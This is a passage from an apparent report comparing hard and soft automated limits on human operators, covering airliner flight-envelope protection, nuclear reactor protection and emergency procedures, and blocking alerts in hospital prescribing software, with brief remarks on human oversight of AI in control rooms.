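Airbus argues mainly that a hard limit lets pilots react faster. Airliners do not usually have a load factor gauge, and a pilot who is afraid of breaking the aircraft may pull too late or too gently, as Rogers concedes. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull fully at once. John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Aviation Today that the idea was to keep aircraft out of situations where anyone needs more than 2.5 g. Few pilots come near that figure even in training, and he saw no reason to let them fly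 in such unfamiliar conditions.

Rogers replied that hitting the ground does more damage than overstressing the airframe. Regulations require a 50% margin above the 2.5 g limit, so the structure must withstand about 3.8 g. He could imagine an undamaged aircraft flying into a hillside at 2.5 g when a slightly harder pull would have cleared it.

Some rough mechanics show what the extra load factor is worth. An aircraft at speed V, pulling out of a dive at angle γ with load factor n, loses a height of about

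V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)).

At 300 knots in a 30-degree dive, that comes to about 710 feet at 2.5 g and 430 feet at 3.5 g. The formula assumes constant speed and an instant build-up of load factor, so it overstates the advantage of the harder pull. Even so, a difference of nearly 300 feet could easily determine whether an aircraft clears a ridge.

Rogers wanted to go further. An A320 at its take-off weight of 169,750 pounds has to withstand 2.5 g plus a 50% margin. At the 130,000 pounds it might weigh during descent, the same total load equals 4.9 g. Rogers also reported that an Airbus engineering executive told him no analysis supported the higher figure. Whether a wing or tail breaks depends on more than the weight of the fuel.

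His main example was China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP crossing the Pacific at 41,000 feet in 1985. The crew shut down the outer right engine after it had trouble. The autopilot kept the wings level by applying more and more aileron until it reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and fell to about 9,000 feet in two minutes. Forces of more than 5 g during the dive tore off the whole left elevator, most of the right one and parts of the tailplane. The crew regained control and landed in San Francisco.

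Lauber, however, argued that an Airbus would never have entered the dive, because its low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. The autopilot had also hidden the problem by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned automatic controls could. The aircraft pulled 5 g but may not have needed to, since the crew recovered with 9,000 feet to spare. Ellerbroek, Rodriguez Martin and colleagues think that hard limits would have made the recovery impossible, but they give no calculation in *Design and evaluation of a Flight Envelope Protection haptic feedback system* (2016).

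Rogers proposed replacing the hard limit with a soft one. He would keep Airbus's full-stick response but add a button on the stick that allowed another half g with each press, up to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that an extra half g could take an aircraft from the edge of a stall into a full stall, and that nobody had the data to write procedures or training for such a button.

### Situations the designers missed

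The argument about g stems from a disagreement about how much designers can foresee. Lauber admitted that there were probably circumstances Airbus had not thought of, and Rogers had examples from several kinds of aircraft.

Airbus gave the A320 an interlock to prevent pilots from using reverse thrust or the ground spoilers, which reduce the wing's lift, while in the air. The software treated the aircraft as landed only when both main wheels carried enough weight. When an A320 landed at Warsaw in bad weather in 1993, it skimmed over water on the runway without putting enough weight on its wheels. The crew could not slow it down for some time, and it overran the runway. Airbus changed the logic so that weight on one wheel would partly extend the speed brakes, but at the time of Rogers's report it had not added the emergency override that the accident report suggested studying.

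Designers of the F-16 fighter had not predicted a type of deep stall. The aircraft's hard limits left pilots too little control to recover from it, so they had to eject until a later change added a manual override. The designers of the A300, an older Airbus, assumed that no aircraft would ever roll faster than 40 degrees a second and used that rate to trigger an equipment reset. During one upset the aircraft rolled that fast, and the crew temporarily lost all their displays.

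These cases show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs. Nearly every command beyond the limits is a mistake, but a false block could kill everyone aboard, so applying the expected-loss model requires a figure for how rare false blocks are.

### What happened when pilots tried both

Rogers's committee then compared the two designs in flight. Four pilots flew a Boeing 777-300, and three of them also flew an Airbus A330-200. They practised escaping terrain from a descent of 1,500 feet a minute, pulling up either gently, at about 3 or 4 degrees of pitch a second, or hard, which on the Airbus meant full back stick. The table shows how much height each aircraft lost and how long it stayed below the height at which the pilot began to pull up.

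| | A330, gentle | A330, hard | 777, gentle | 777, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landing configuration | 75 ft, 7.8 s | 35 ft, 5.3 s | 50 ft, 5.7 s | 67 ft, 4.8 s |
| Descent, flaps in | 68 ft, 5.7 s | 40 ft, 3.4 s | 80 ft, 4.7 s | 60 ft, 3.1 s |

On the Airbus, pulling fully back was better in both configurations and needed no special training. On the 777, the hard pull lost more height than the gentle one in the landing configuration. The 777's soft limits let a skilled pilot pull too hard, raising the nose to 30 degrees and using up the aircraft's speed. The aircraft gained 900 feet, then stopped climbing at 105 knots with full thrust.

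The committee found no clear advantage for either aircraft in raw performance, but its pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus. They still preferred Boeing's soft limits. Rogers called this preference a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of situations the designers had not foreseen. He was arguing against the Airbus design and, to his credit, published results that mostly favoured it.

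The test has weaknesses. Each figure comes from one run, the descents began at different speeds (250 knots in the Airbus, 300 in the Boeing), and a data table in the same report gives slightly different height losses for the Airbus in its landing configuration. More importantly, the load factor never went above 1.83 g in the Airbus runs that Rogers reported, or above 2.25 g in the 777, so the flights did not test the 2.5 g limit the two sides were arguing about. The flights did support Airbus's claim that a pilot can pull fully and at once.

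Rogers also found that none of the US airlines flying these Airbuses used the full-stick escape. They had kept the gentler pull designed for older aircraft because they did not think it prudent to change, and United switched only after his tests. For years, their pilots had flown with the hard limit but without its main benefit.

Simulator research has come closer to separating the effects of limits from those of warnings. Ellerbroek and colleagues had seven A330 pilots fly a simulated A320 through windshear (a sudden change of wind) and through an approach with ice building up on the wings. Stall protection was either on or off, and the side stick either stayed passive or became stiffer and shook near the limits. In the windshear, the feedback helped pilots stay close to the intended angle of attack, especially without stall protection. Feedback without stall protection is much like Boeing's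 soft limit, and it worked on the kind of small stick that Rogers had thought unsuitable.

Workload ratings did not change, and the icing flights showed no clear pattern, though one pilot stalled and crashed while turning towards the runway. The experiment compared a hard limit with no limit, so it does not show whether Airbus's or Boeing's approach is better. The benefit may also depend on practice. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* describes an earlier vibrating design that did not help pilots in their first emergency but might have had some value in training.

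### Limits on thrust

Rogers had a stronger case on engines. Airliner engines also have computers that cap how much thrust the pilot can command, and some caps have nothing to do with safety. One airline limited its A319s to 22,000 pounds of thrust per engine, although the aircraft were certified for 23,500. Rogers attributed such limits to fuel costs and engine wear.

In United's simulators, a pilot flew an A320 through two models of windshear after take-off, with two sets of engines that differed in thrust by about 10%. With the more powerful engines, the average height loss fell from 495 to 395 feet in one model and from 185 to 120 feet in the other. These averages come from a small number of runs, but more thrust would be expected to reduce height loss.

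McDonnell Douglas had already found a compromise for the MD-90. Pushing the thrust levers to a bar gave 25,000 or 28,000 pounds per engine, depending on the version, and pushing them hard through the bar gave more than 30,000. The bar made it unlikely that a pilot would wear out the engines by accident, but a pilot about to hit the ground could still push through it. This doesn't suit every aircraft, because on some, very high thrust makes the nose hard to control or the aircraft hard to keep straight after an engine failure. Where a cap exists to save money, though, a soft stop gets nearly all the saving and leaves the reserve thrust available to the pilot.

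### A ditching at full back stick

In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched it in the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB found that he had flown the last part of the approach more slowly than he intended, which raised the angle of attack enough to activate the aircraft's stall protection. Just before touchdown he pulled the stick fully back, and the NTSB noted that the protection let him do this without any risk of stalling.

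The software also damps changes in pitch at high angles of attack, so the aircraft pitched up less than the pilot commanded in his final pull, even though the wing had not reached its maximum angle. The aircraft hit the water descending at about 12.5 feet a second, against the 3.5 that its ditching certification assumed, and the impact broke open the rear fuselage. The NTSB mainly blamed the low speed for the hard touchdown, but it also wanted Airbus pilots to learn that the protection can weaken their commands in this way. It is hard to know how much a stronger pitch-up would have helped at such a low speed, though a stall just above the river would almost certainly have been worse.

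### When the sensors are wrong

A false sensor reading can trigger envelope protection, as one triggered MCAS. In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its data units began sending brief, false spikes in the angle of attack. The software was meant to filter them out, but its designers had not fully considered spikes that kept recurring. The protection twice pitched the nose sharply down, reaching a load factor of −0.8 g and injuring more than 100 people.

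An override button might have spared the crew the second dive if they had worked out that the protection was causing the trouble. Niedermeier and Lambregts doubt that pilots can do this in the time they have, because so many sensors feed into the controls. They add that investigators knew of no other such event in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, which puts the rate within the certification requirements.

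Protection can also surprise a crew when the readings are correct. In 2000, turbulence over the North Atlantic triggered the angle-of-attack protection on an A340 at 36,000 feet. The system added thrust and held the threshold angle of attack because nobody touched the stick for 18 seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 6,000 feet a minute and reached 38,400 feet, passing dangerously close to an A330 at 37,000 feet. A light push on the stick would have ended the climb, but the crew got no sound or message indicating that the protection was on.

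Faulty sensors can also cause trouble in aircraft with soft limits. In 2005 a 777 climbing near Perth pitched up to nearly 20 degrees after an accelerometer failed and the software resumed using another that had failed earlier. Much of this risk therefore comes from fly-by-wire itself, whichever kind of limit the designer chooses.

A more recent upset in that wider category occurred on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly dropped its nose and diverted to Tampa. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that US investigators counted 22 injured, more than early reports had suggested. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reproduces the alert that Airbus sent to airlines a month later. The autopilot had stayed engaged throughout, and Airbus traced the event to one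 of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons. Solar flares could corrupt that computer's data when it ran software version L104.

Airbus had airlines replace L104 with a version called L103+. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the change, roughly half of the A320-family aircraft in service. Most needed only a short update in the cockpit, but about 1,000 older aircraft needed more work. Airlines worked quickly, and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

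The manufacturer gave this explanation, and said only that intense radiation "may" corrupt the data. The explanation involves bad data in a control computer, so the event is weak evidence on whether envelope limits should be hard or soft. It does show that when thousands of aircraft share the same code, a designer's error can be present on half a fleet at once, whereas a pilot's error usually endangers one flight.

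### When the limits disappear

According to Airbus, normal law stays active after any single system failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of its protections. The aircraft then reverts to "alternate law" or "direct law", which do not limit the pilot's stick commands in the same way. The aircraft is most likely to revert when something else has already gone wrong.

In November 2008, an A320 was on a test flight near Perpignan, France, at the end of its lease. The crew slowed down to check that the stall protection worked. Two of the three vanes that measure angle of attack had frozen in place, and the software, which compared all three, rejected the only correct one, so the protection never activated. Meanwhile the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up to hold the aircraft level as it slowed.

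When the aircraft stalled, the controls reverted to direct law and the automatic trim stopped. The crew applied full thrust and pushed the stick fully forward for 25 seconds, but the nose rose from 8 to 58 degrees because the elevators could not overcome the nose-up force from the tailplane and the engines. Nobody turned the trim wheel, although the main display showed a message to use manual trim. French investigators thought that being used to automatic trim had made it hard to return to trimming by hand. The crash killed all seven people aboard.

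Six months later, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 crossing the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, the controls reverted to alternate law, and the crew lost stall protection as well as airspeed data. The co-pilot held the nose up for long periods. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, and the crew did not act on the stall warning. Because the co-pilot kept pulling back, the automatic trim moved the tailplane fully nose-up, where it stayed until the aircraft hit the sea. All 228 people aboard died.

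In normal law, holding the stick back would not have stalled the aircraft, and full back stick is the recommended escape from terrain. In alternate law, when rare conditions have removed the limits that prevent a stall, the same action can be fatal. It is impossible to establish whether this difference influenced the co-pilot, but the design is awkward because the crew has to notice the change while dealing with whatever caused it.

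### Which flying skills fade

Many people took Air France 447 as proof that airline pilots had forgotten how to fly. Casner and colleagues tested a version of that claim in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The experimenters varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

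The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills and could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

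This slightly changes Bainbridge's account of deskilling. She expected fine control to deteriorate first, but here pilots retained it better than their awareness of what was happening. The finding also fits part of Air France 447, in which the crew recognised neither the instrument problem nor the stall. The comparison is imperfect because the co-pilot's handling was also poor, and flying a simulated 747 under near-familiar procedures is very different from flying a stalled A330 over the ocean at night.

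The experimenters also tested the pilots only once, so the study can't show how much skill anyone had lost. Some pilots may never have been good at the mental tasks, and mind-wandering may accompany weak performance without causing it. If the result is right, though, an hour of hand-flying each month will not be enough. Pilots would also need to practice working out where they are and which instruments to trust when the usual displays are missing.

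Envelope protection may affect pilots' skills independently of the autopilot. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe a simulator study in which pilots thought that people used to aircraft without speed stability would find a reversion harder because they would have to relearn trimming. This was the pilots' opinion rather than a measured result, but the crash near Perpignan makes it believable.

### The accident record

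Protection has also prevented stalls, but these are hard to count because they don't end in crashes. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. Soon after the count was published, fly-by-wire aircraft crashed near Perpignan and in the Atlantic, in both cases after faulty sensors had disabled the protection.

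Luck is an unlikely but possible explanation for why none of the 27 accidents involved these aircraft. How unlikely depends on their share of the world's flying. If they made up a fifth of it and had the same risk as the rest, the chance that all 27 accidents would miss them is 0.8 to the power of 27, or about one in 400. If they made up a tenth, the chance is about one in 17. Their share changed throughout the period, since fly-by-wire airliners were rare in 1993 and common by 2008.

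Airbus claims that loss-of-control accidents fell by 89% with the latest generation of airliners, which have envelope protection. The company sorts jets into four generations in its accident statistics. The third introduced electronic displays and flight management computers, and the fourth added fly-by-wire with envelope protection. If the 89% applied evenly, for every nine such accidents on the older aircraft there would be about one on the newer ones over the same number of flights.

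Protection probably explains much of the difference between the two generations, because it acts directly on stalls and extreme attitudes, and the stall record supports this. But newer aircraft also have younger parts and often better warning systems. Airlines with more money for training and maintenance tend to buy them first, and pilots everywhere have learned from earlier accidents. A fairer comparison would match aircraft of similar age, flown by similar airlines in the same years. The figure also comes from a company that sells protection as an advantage of its products. That is not evidence that the figure is wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent count.

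Even if it were perfect, this statistic would not settle the dispute between Rogers and Lauber. Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, as aircraft with envelope protection, so the statistic compares aircraft that have either hard or soft limits with aircraft that have neither. Separating the effects of hard and soft limits would require comparing loss-of-control accidents on, say, the A330 and the 777, but both types have had so few that one more crash could reverse the result. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concludes that each manufacturer's philosophy carries its own risks and that pilots need it to be applied consistently.

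## Reactor operators, automatic protection and written procedures

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether a pilot should be able to exceed a flight limit, but nuclear engineers have mostly agreed that equipment should protect the reactor in the first minutes of a serious accident without waiting for the operators. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a core that loses its cooling water can still melt.

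### Protection without the operator

In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. That water heats a second loop of water in the steam generators, and the resulting steam drives the turbine. If pressure, temperature or power crosses a limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets holding up the control rods. The rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Engineers call this a reactor trip. If the pressure falls so far that the reactor may be losing water, a second system, called safety injection, pumps more water in.

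After a large pipe breaks, water escapes before operators can work out what has happened. Designers therefore have to show that the plant would stay safe for a set period without their help. Regulators in several countries, including Germany, have used a period of 30 minutes. Under the US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, designers instead add up, for each task, the time a crew needs to recognise the event and carry out each action, and they automate the task if the total is too long.

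The early evidence for these intervals was thin. Researchers preparing the US standard found few records of how long operators had taken in real accidents, so they relied heavily on simulators. More recently, *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) drew on several industries to estimate that people need up to about 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis, which would leave a 30-minute rule with a fair margin.

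The 30-minute rule is an assumption in a calculation, and operators can still use the controls during that time. They sometimes have good reasons to switch protection off. Several instruments usually measure the same quantity, so technicians can bypass one to test it while the others continue to provide protection. A crew that lowers the pressure on purpose may have to block safety injection, because the falling pressure would otherwise trigger it. If a leak then develops, someone has to notice it and start the injection by hand.

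### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. With less heat leaving the reactor, its pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank with a cushion of steam that controls the pressure of the reactor's water. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. The crew assumed it had shut because a light on the panel showed that the electric power holding it open had gone off.

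About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started safety injection at 1,000 gallons a minute. That was the correct response to a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising, which normally means that the system holds too much water. But steam was escaping through the valve at the top, and water was rising to replace it. As water elsewhere began to boil, the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The level gauge was probably accurate, but the crew had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel.

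The operators had been trained to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level and not to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water. Without a steam cushion, a small change in volume causes a large change in pressure, which can damage the plant. About five minutes into the accident, they cut water injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. About 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the reactor's coolant, escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The reduced flow replaced less than a third of this loss, although full injection would have replaced it three times over. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage.

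President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the injection alone. This is about as clear a case for a hard stop as any in the report so far, because the automatic action was right and the crew overrode it. The crew also had evidence of their mistake, since the pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, but they took more than four hours to realise it.

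But the crew had also followed a rule about pressurizer level, which was itself a constraint and did not allow for a leak at the top of the pressurizer. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) agreed that keeping the cooling on would have made the accident minor, but did not accept "operator error" as its fundamental cause. It found that the operators' training had not prepared them for serious accidents, and that the relevant procedures could be read as telling them to do what they did. Thirteen months before the accident, after a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an engineer at the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had warned that crews were mistakenly turning off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

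The accident also exposed a gap in how designers accounted for operators. Roger Mattson, a director at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the commissioners that people had seen the operator as "a force for good", so leaving him out of the analysis seemed cautious. But an analysis that ignores the crew's help also ignores any harm they might do, and this crew did the decisive harm within minutes.

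### What a lock on injection would do

Suppose a designer responded by locking injection on for the first 30 minutes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which can test such a proposal. The analyst first maps who or what controls each process and what information each controller receives. The analyst then asks when it would be dangerous to give each control action, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

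The table below is the author's own illustration, for the single action "reduce injection".

| What the operator does | When it is dangerous | What can happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduces injection | The reactor is losing water | The core is uncovered, as at Three Mile Island |
| Does not reduce it | A steam generator tube has burst | Injection keeps the pressure up and drives radioactive water through the broken tube |
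| Does not reduce it | Injection started by mistake and there is no leak | The system fills and forces water through relief valves, which may stick open |
| Reduces it too early | The pressure has recovered only briefly | The leak overtakes the injection again |
| Reduces it too late | The damaged steam generator is already full | Radioactive water can escape through its steam valves |

The lock would prevent the first danger and, for 30 minutes, the fourth. But if a tube burst or injection started by mistake, it would force the crew to leave the injection running. A designer who listed only the operator's possible errors at Three Mile Island would miss these dangers, because they come from not stopping the injection.

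A better barrier would let the crew reduce injection only when the reactor had enough water and that water was well below its boiling point. Bainbridge preferred this kind of barrier, which checks effects rather than actions. It would depend on its sensors, though, and MCAS showed how badly a protection can behave when a sensor is wrong. STPA covers this too, because the analyst also asks what could lead someone to give the wrong command, such as a light that shows whether a valve has power rather than whether it is shut. STPA does not estimate how often each danger will arise, so choosing between the lock and the conditional barrier still takes accident data or judgement.

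### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded while operators were testing how much electricity a turbine could supply as it coasted to a stop. They had disabled several protections, partly so that they could keep the reactor running and repeat the test if the first attempt failed.

That August, Soviet officials explained the accident at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting in Vienna. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they said that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned the design's weaknesses into a disaster. Valery Legasov, who presented their account, also faulted the designers for not foreseeing that operators might deliberately switch off the standard protections. British engineers at the meeting described interlocks that shut the reactor down if anyone tried to switch off an important safety system.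 On the Soviet account, Chernobyl was another strong argument for hard stops.

In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, the IAEA's safety advisers revised the account of the disaster. According to the IAEA, new information led them to shift the emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. The crew had, for example, disabled a trip that would have shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped. Investigators first thought this was the fatal error, but according to a later timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, disabling the trip probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds. The shutdown itself set off the power surge. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, and when they entered the core from near the top, the graphite displaced water and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom.

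The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl could increase the reactor's power only when too few control rods were already in the core, and a written rule covered that condition. Below the equivalent of 26 rods, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. They went below the limit and ran the test at far lower power than planned, so they bear some of the responsibility. But Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl and similar plants thought the rule was for controlling how power was spread through the core. The reactor's documentation did not mention that an emergency shutdown with few rods inserted could increase power.

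According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, the crew's bypasses were also part of the test plan, which the plant had sent to the regulator in January 1986. The managers took the lack of a reply as approval. An interlock that shut the reactor down at 15 rods might well have prevented the accident, but restoring the turbine trip would not have. The case supports constraining operators only if the designer knows which action is dangerous, and here the people who wrote the rule had not passed on the most important reason for it.

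### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before Three Mile Island, emergency procedures were mostly event-based. A crew had to identify the accident before choosing a procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions.

US plants afterwards moved to symptom-based procedures, in which the crew uses instrument readings to identify and restore whatever the reactor lacks, even if no one has identified the fault. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, one crew member keeps checking a short list of safety functions, such as core cooling and the steam generators' ability to carry heat away. A colour shows the status of each function, and a red status takes priority over whatever procedure the crew is following.

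Under these procedures, crews based injection decisions on subcooling as well as pressurizer level. Subcooling is how far the water is below its boiling point at the current pressure. At Three Mile Island it had fallen to zero within minutes, although the pressurizer looked full. Crews no longer had to identify the accident first, but the procedures were highly prescriptive, and crews had to work through them step by step.

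### When the procedures did not fit

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested what crews did when these procedures did not fully cover the situation. Their report for the NRC, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, covers 38 simulator runs at two US plants. The crews, usually of four or five people, included both working shifts and licensed office staff. Both plants simulated the same two emergencies, each in its own version.

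| Emergency | Runs | Where the procedures fell short | How crews did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor water leaks into a low-pressure cooling system, plant 1 | 11 | One step told crews to find and isolate the leak, but not how | 8 found a single explanation for all the symptoms |
| The same leak spreads to another system, plant 2 | 9 | Crews could not always reach the procedure for this leak | At least 7 acted to isolate the damaged part |
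| Steam generators lose their water supply and a relief valve leaks, plant 1 | 8 | They gave no guidance on the leaking valve | 5 identified the leak |
| The same, but the crew restores the water supply, plant 2 | 10 | Some later steps would have undone the repair | 8 closed off the leaking valve, 3 of them as routine |

The leaking valve closely resembled the one at Three Mile Island. Its indicator showed it as closed, and the pressurizer level eventually rose while the pressure fell. Fifteen years after the accident, three of the eight crews at plant 1 still did not recognise what was happening.

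At plant 1, the procedure had also required crews to block automatic injection while they tried to restore the water supply, with a caution that they might have to start injection by hand "if conditions degrade". Conditions degraded, and steam collected in the top of the reactor vessel. But six of the eight crews said afterwards that they believed they could not act until they met an explicit criterion. One supervisor searched the procedure and concluded there was "nothing that jumps me beyond this step".

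The clearest of those criteria was a vessel level below 40%. In one run the level fell to 76%, but the experimenters ended every run before it reached 40%, so nobody knows whether the crews would have waited that long. Waiting was defensible, because injection could have delayed the return of the water supply. But Roth and colleagues found that few crews weighed the two risks against each other, and that most didn't realise the procedure left the decision to them.

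Crews at plant 2 were more willing to depart from the written procedures. After restoring the water supply, they returned to a procedure that called for closing the valves the water was flowing through. All eight crews that reached this step skipped it. A later step called for injection because the pressure was low. All seven crews that reached it refused, because they judged that they had lowered the pressure themselves by cooling the plant. Five were right, but the other two still had a leaking valve and needed the injection.

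One of those two crews later started injection because a different written criterion, loss of subcooling, was met. In that run, following the rule corrected the crew's judgement. Another crew followed a written criterion at once and started injection although there was no leak.

Elsewhere, crews corrected the procedures. One crew with a leak was caught in a loop between two procedures. The first required turning off most of the injection pumps, which lowered the pressure, and the second required turning them back on, which raised it and sent the crew back to the first. Their technical adviser worked out that leaving one pump off would let them move on to cooling the plant. Another crew spotted a wording error that would have sent them to the procedure for a burst steam generator tube when they had no sign of one.

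Understanding the situation also helped crews catch their own mistakes. In three of 20 runs, a crew missed an instruction to change procedures. All three crews noticed within two steps because they came to an action that made no sense in the circumstances. In the emergencies with a leak into the cooling system, crews that split up, with some members following the procedure while others looked for the leak, reached the cooldown procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. This comparison covers only 16 crews, and better crews may have been more likely to split up.

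Roth and colleagues conclude that operators need to understand the plant and the reasons behind the procedures, because nobody can write steps for every combination of faults. They acknowledge two other interpretations of their results. Plants could rewrite the faulty procedures, or they could accept that the procedures are meant to prevent core damage and will not always handle a fault in the best way. There is considerable support for the second interpretation. In each emergency, at least one crew failed to identify the problem, yet Roth and colleagues believe that following the procedures by rote would eventually have prevented severe core damage every time, although the plant's condition would have become much worse first.

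The experiment cannot show which policy is safer overall, because the researchers chose emergencies that the procedures handled badly and no group had to follow every step literally. Strict procedures may well work better than improvisation in ordinary emergencies. Two crews wrongly refused injection, which suggests that freedom to depart from a step needs a safeguard, and the subcooling criterion served as one.

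### AI in the control room

AI could add another kind of instruction to the control room, advice from a system whose reasons the crew may be unable to check. The NRC's website carries a slide about this, *AI Guardrails for Human Use* from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), based on the society's policy statement. An outside expert contributed the slide, and it is not NRC policy. It warns that AI handles unforeseen situations poorly and can bias the people using it. It recommends testing the operator and the AI together and giving the system a safe state to fall back on. A reactor trip is an obvious candidate, though someone or something must still keep the core cool.

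Johnsen and Park discuss the European Union's AI Act, which requires designers of high-risk systems to let people monitor them and intervene. They consider this too weak for safety-critical work and prefer "meaningful human control", which depends on whether people with ordinary abilities could actually prevent the accident. Their paper is not specifically about nuclear plants, but their 10-minute figure would be hard to meet for an AI that adjusted a reactor. If a wrong adjustment could do serious harm in two minutes, a supervisor with a stop button would usually be too late, and the plant would need an automatic limit on what the AI could do.

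## Prescribing software that blocks an order

Hospital doctors prescribe drugs through software called computerized physician order entry. It checks every order and can interrupt a doctor many times a day, whereas a reactor's protection system can go for years without acting. A doctor or nurse practitioner chooses the drug and dose on a screen, and the order reaches the pharmacy and the ward at once. Nobody has to decipher handwriting, and the software can compare the order with the patient's weight, allergies and other medicines before anyone gives the drug.

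*Using a computerized provider order entry system* cites research in which order entry cut medication errors in adults by 55%, or by 83% when the software also gave advanced decision advice. Children's doses are especially easy to get wrong because doctors calculate them from weight and age, and tenfold overdoses are a common mistake. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* summarises a review of 20 trials in children, 15 of which counted medication errors. Errors fell in 13 of those 15, but only nine of the reductions were statistically significant. Many medication errors injure nobody, so these figures don't measure how much harm the software prevents.

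### Why clinicians override most alerts

Interaction alerts rely on a database of drug pairs. If a doctor orders a drug that the database pairs with one the patient already takes, a window describes the risk and often suggests a change. Usually the doctor can close the window by clicking or giving a reason, which makes the alert a soft stop.

About 6% to 8% of orders trigger an alert, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, and clinicians override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites a rate of 86.3% for allergy alerts, which had risen over time.

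Many of these overrides are correct. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes the high override rates to alerts with little clinical relevance, poor screen design and inconsistent drug databases. HealthExec's *JAMIA* describes a study in which reviewers examined 487 alerts and judged the clinician's response inappropriate for only 82 (17%). The reviewers initially agreed on 78% of the alerts, so their judgments were partly subjective.

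A 90% override rate does damage mainly because clinicians don't reliably pick out the tenth of alerts that matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding false alarms becomes a habit, so that clinicians also miss alerts that could prevent an injury. This is hard to avoid because dangerous orders are rare. Interruptive alerts still do some good. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, summarises a review in which 17 of 23 hospital studies found a significant benefit.

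### A trial of a near-hard stop

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought a firmer alert might work better. He and his colleagues tested one on the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In a press release from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom described this as one of very few drug interactions that researchers had shown to matter.

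The team published the trial in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes some parts of it more fully. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together. The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to keep getting these calls or to get a new alert. They analysed results for 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training.

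The new alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic first, and one ordering the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy. The alert was nearly a hard stop, but clinicians could also bypass it by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which they did only seven times.

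The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, they counted orders that would have set off the alert.

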